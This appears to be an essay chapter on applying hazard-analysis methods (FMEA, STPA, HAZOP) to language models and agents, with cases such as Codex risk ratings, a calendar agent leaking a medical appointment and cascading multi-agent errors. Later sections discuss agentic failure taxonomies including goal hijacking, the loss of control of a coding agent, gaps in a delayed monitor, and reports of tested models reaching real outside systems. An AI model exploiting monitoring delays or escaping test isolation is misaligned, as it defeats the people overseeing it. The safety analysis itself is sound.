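Khlaaf and co-authors describe a method OpenAI used for Codex, a language model trained to write computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) had already described some of the hazards. The method begins by testing what the model can do, because a conventional risk assessment assumes analysts already know how a system can fail.

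Codex handled two or three variables that depended on each other but struggled with four or more. It also failed to coordinate computations that run at the same time. A one-word change in the instructions often determined whether the code was correct, so two programmers who wanted the same program could get very different results.

The analysts used these tests to estimate how likely each hazard was, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and looked up each combination in a table instead of multiplying scores. The paper gives three sample rows:

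| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses Codex to help build a weapons or aerospace system | 1E | 3E |
| Codex writes code that disadvantages some groups | 2B | 2C |
| Codex adds more defects to code that already contains a bug | 2B | 2C |

A rating of 2B requires the company to stop and correct the problem immediately, while 2C leaves the decision to senior management. In the third row, a programmer enters code with a mistake, perhaps one too subtle to notice, and Codex adds more defects when it continues the code. The finished program may expose the data of people who have never heard of Codex. The controls include tools that scan the code for security flaws.

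The first row is less convincing. Its controls limit how many requests a user can make and how many helper functions Codex generates. These limits might make misuse less likely, but the table lowers the severity instead, even though delaying someone who is building a weapon doesn't make the weapon less deadly.

The probability rating of E in this row also depended on the fact that Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of software. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that the risk may grow as the model improves, and they call for continuous testing. If a newer model raised the probability from E to C, the rating would change from "acceptable with management review" to "unacceptable", even if the model made fewer mistakes than Codex. A more capable train-door model can be expected only to lower the occurrence scores, but after every improvement to a general-purpose model, the analyst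 has to check whether some scores should go up.

### Analysing the work around the model

Analysts who don't have a list of outputs can also analyse the steps that people and other software carry out around the model. Practitioners had told Rismani and colleagues that a model is hard to divide into functions. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) instead divided up the development and use of an image generator. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and then applied FMEA and STPA to three stages.

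| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the finished product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the two lists didn't describe all the same problems. Both methods found that a filter for removing non-English text could also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The model would then never learn to draw what those words mean, and artists from those groups would find it less useful. STPA also drew attention to the people involved. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to add the necessary filters, a problem that examining the filters alone would not reveal.

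Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, with comments from three co-authors. A second analyst might have produced a different list, as the second hospital team did in London. The group compared its findings with published research, but this can only confirm that a failure is real, not that the list is complete. They also left out the model's internal structure. The study therefore shows how to find problems in the process around a model, but an artist couldn't use it to predict which prompts will produce a harmful image.

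### From one answer to a series of actions

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a calendar or an email account. The model selects an action, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model processes before it selects the next action. Because this is a closed loop, analyzing a single prediction is too narrow.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change an event and send emails. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but mentions the appointment in the email.

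This email would pass every check in the table of suggested replies, since it is on topic, true, polite, unbiased and on time. Reading the calendar was also correct. The harm came from combining the two steps, because the agent put something it had read in the calendar into the email.

Listing every combination isn't practical. With three tools and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, before counting what the emails might say. With 20 tools, there are about ten trillion. An analyst can instead take one action at a time and ask how it could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a six-part checklist from STPA to examine how data scientists modify the language models in a system. The same checklist works for the calendar agent's action "email the participants about the change":

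| The action is | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Absent | A colleague turns up at the old time |
| Incorrect | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| Mistimed | The email arrives after the meeting has begun |
| Out of sequence | The agent announces a new time, then fails to change the calendar |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps sending emails about trivial changes |
| Stopped early | The agent informs two of the five participants |

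Doshi and colleagues use STPA to turn such losses into rules. One prohibits emails containing information that should be kept private from the recipient. Another requires the agent to email every participant after each change. A separate program would check each action before the agent takes it and block it, allow it or ask the user, so the rules would apply whatever text the model produced.

They tested this idea on a simplified mathematical model of the system. Without the rules, a search program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length. They hadn't yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so the agent may still tell everyone about the medical appointment if the calendar labels it as public.

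A remedy can conflict with another requirement here too. One cautious option in the paper is to block all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to check the calendar for clashes, so this could block the emails that the second rule requires. The paper's other options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, avoid this conflict.

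### One early error

If each action had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 40 percent of tasks with 50 actions would contain at least one error. Earlier errors can affect more actions, which this figure doesn't reflect. For example, an error in the second action can affect the 48 that follow.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents. The first forecasts demand and misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The second orders materials for 105,000 units, the third reorganises the factory, and the fourth books lorries and warehouses. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions.

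The last three agents do their jobs correctly, given the number they receive, so testing each one separately would reveal no fault. The braking car had another chance to detect the obstacle with each new camera frame, but nobody here looks at the chart again. Each agent produces another record that seems to confirm the mistake, so a manager who compared the forecast with the orders and the factory schedule would find that they all agreed. A useful check has to use information from outside the chain, such as last year's sales, and happen before the company places an order it can't cancel.

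Agents can also mislead each other without making a false statement. In another of the report's examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents they can use electricity as normal. The sudden demand causes another blackout. A forward analysis could find this hazard if the analyst asked how the receiving agent might misinterpret a correct message, as well as how the message might be wrong.

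### Can anyone list an agent's failures?

Several groups have tried to apply forward analysis to language models and agents. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes for groups of agents within one organisation, including cases where agents built on the same model all make the same mistake, but they say their list isn't comprehensive. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that also covers tools, human procedures and attackers, and links each failure to signs that engineers can observe. One cause it lists is a change in a tool's data format. For example, if a calendar service switches from day/month to month/day, an agent could move a meeting from 3 May to 5 March even though the model hasn't changed.

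Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) came from an FMEA of existing agents and agents the company expected in future. It separates failures that are new with agents from known failures that also affect them. The company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, led the work and published an update, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, in June 2026. According to FeedBagel's summary, *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*, the team added seven failure modes after a year of testing, including "supply chain compromise" and "goal hijacking".

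Pai's criticism of the 2019 list of machine-learning failures applies here too. A compromised supply chain, in which someone has tampered with software the agent relies on, is a cause rather than a failure mode. The failure mode might be that a payment goes to the wrong account, which an ordinary misreading could also cause.

Seven additions to the 2025 list in little more than a year support the view that nobody can list all the ways an agent can fail. They also show that a list can improve if people keep testing the system and record what they find. The 2025 list was a useful starting point, but a company that treated it as complete would have missed the additions.

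Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against FMEA and HAZOP when they analysed a coding agent inside an AI company. They argue that FMEA is less suited to risks that arise from interactions, and that HAZOP assumes clearly defined steps with a clear purpose. They instead used STPA and two related methods, one for finding missing responsibilities in a system's early plans and the other for examining how everyday variations in work can gradually weaken safeguards.

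Working from published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a controller with authority to expand the agent's use but none with authority to restrict it. The company may have unpublished internal rules, so this is a gap in the documents and not necessarily in the company. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay was fast enough. If the agent took one action every ten seconds, it would complete 180 actions before anyone could respond to the first. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards.

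A HAZOP team could have found the monitoring delay by applying the guide word LATE to the monitor. But the team would first have to include the monitor in its description of the system, and STPA's diagram of who controls what makes that more likely.

*Planning for Mistakes* argues that structured methods are worthwhile even without a guarantee of finding everything, because the alternative is unstructured brainstorming or no analysis. Doshi and colleagues are more cautious about general-purpose agents, whose scope they consider too wide for precise safety requirements. They recommend agents with a specific task. These positions are compatible, because an incomplete list of failures can help engineers improve an agent even if it isn't enough to show that the agent is safe.

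How useful the list is depends largely on the agent's tools. The calendar agent can produce countless texts, but its tools only let it list events, change them and send emails. As with the train door, an analyst can trace the consequences of each action without knowing why the model might choose it. Listing actions is much less effective if the agent also has a tool that runs any program it writes, because that tool can do almost anything. In that case, the analyst can instead list the files, accounts and networks that the agent can reach, and ask what would happen if it misused each of them.

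Such a list is only as reliable as the barriers around the agent. For a test, the environmental assumption might be that the agent can't affect anything outside the test environment. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic reported that models under test had reached real outside systems. Engineers should therefore include "the test is not isolated" in the analysis before running the test, and decide who would notice and how quickly they could stop the agent.
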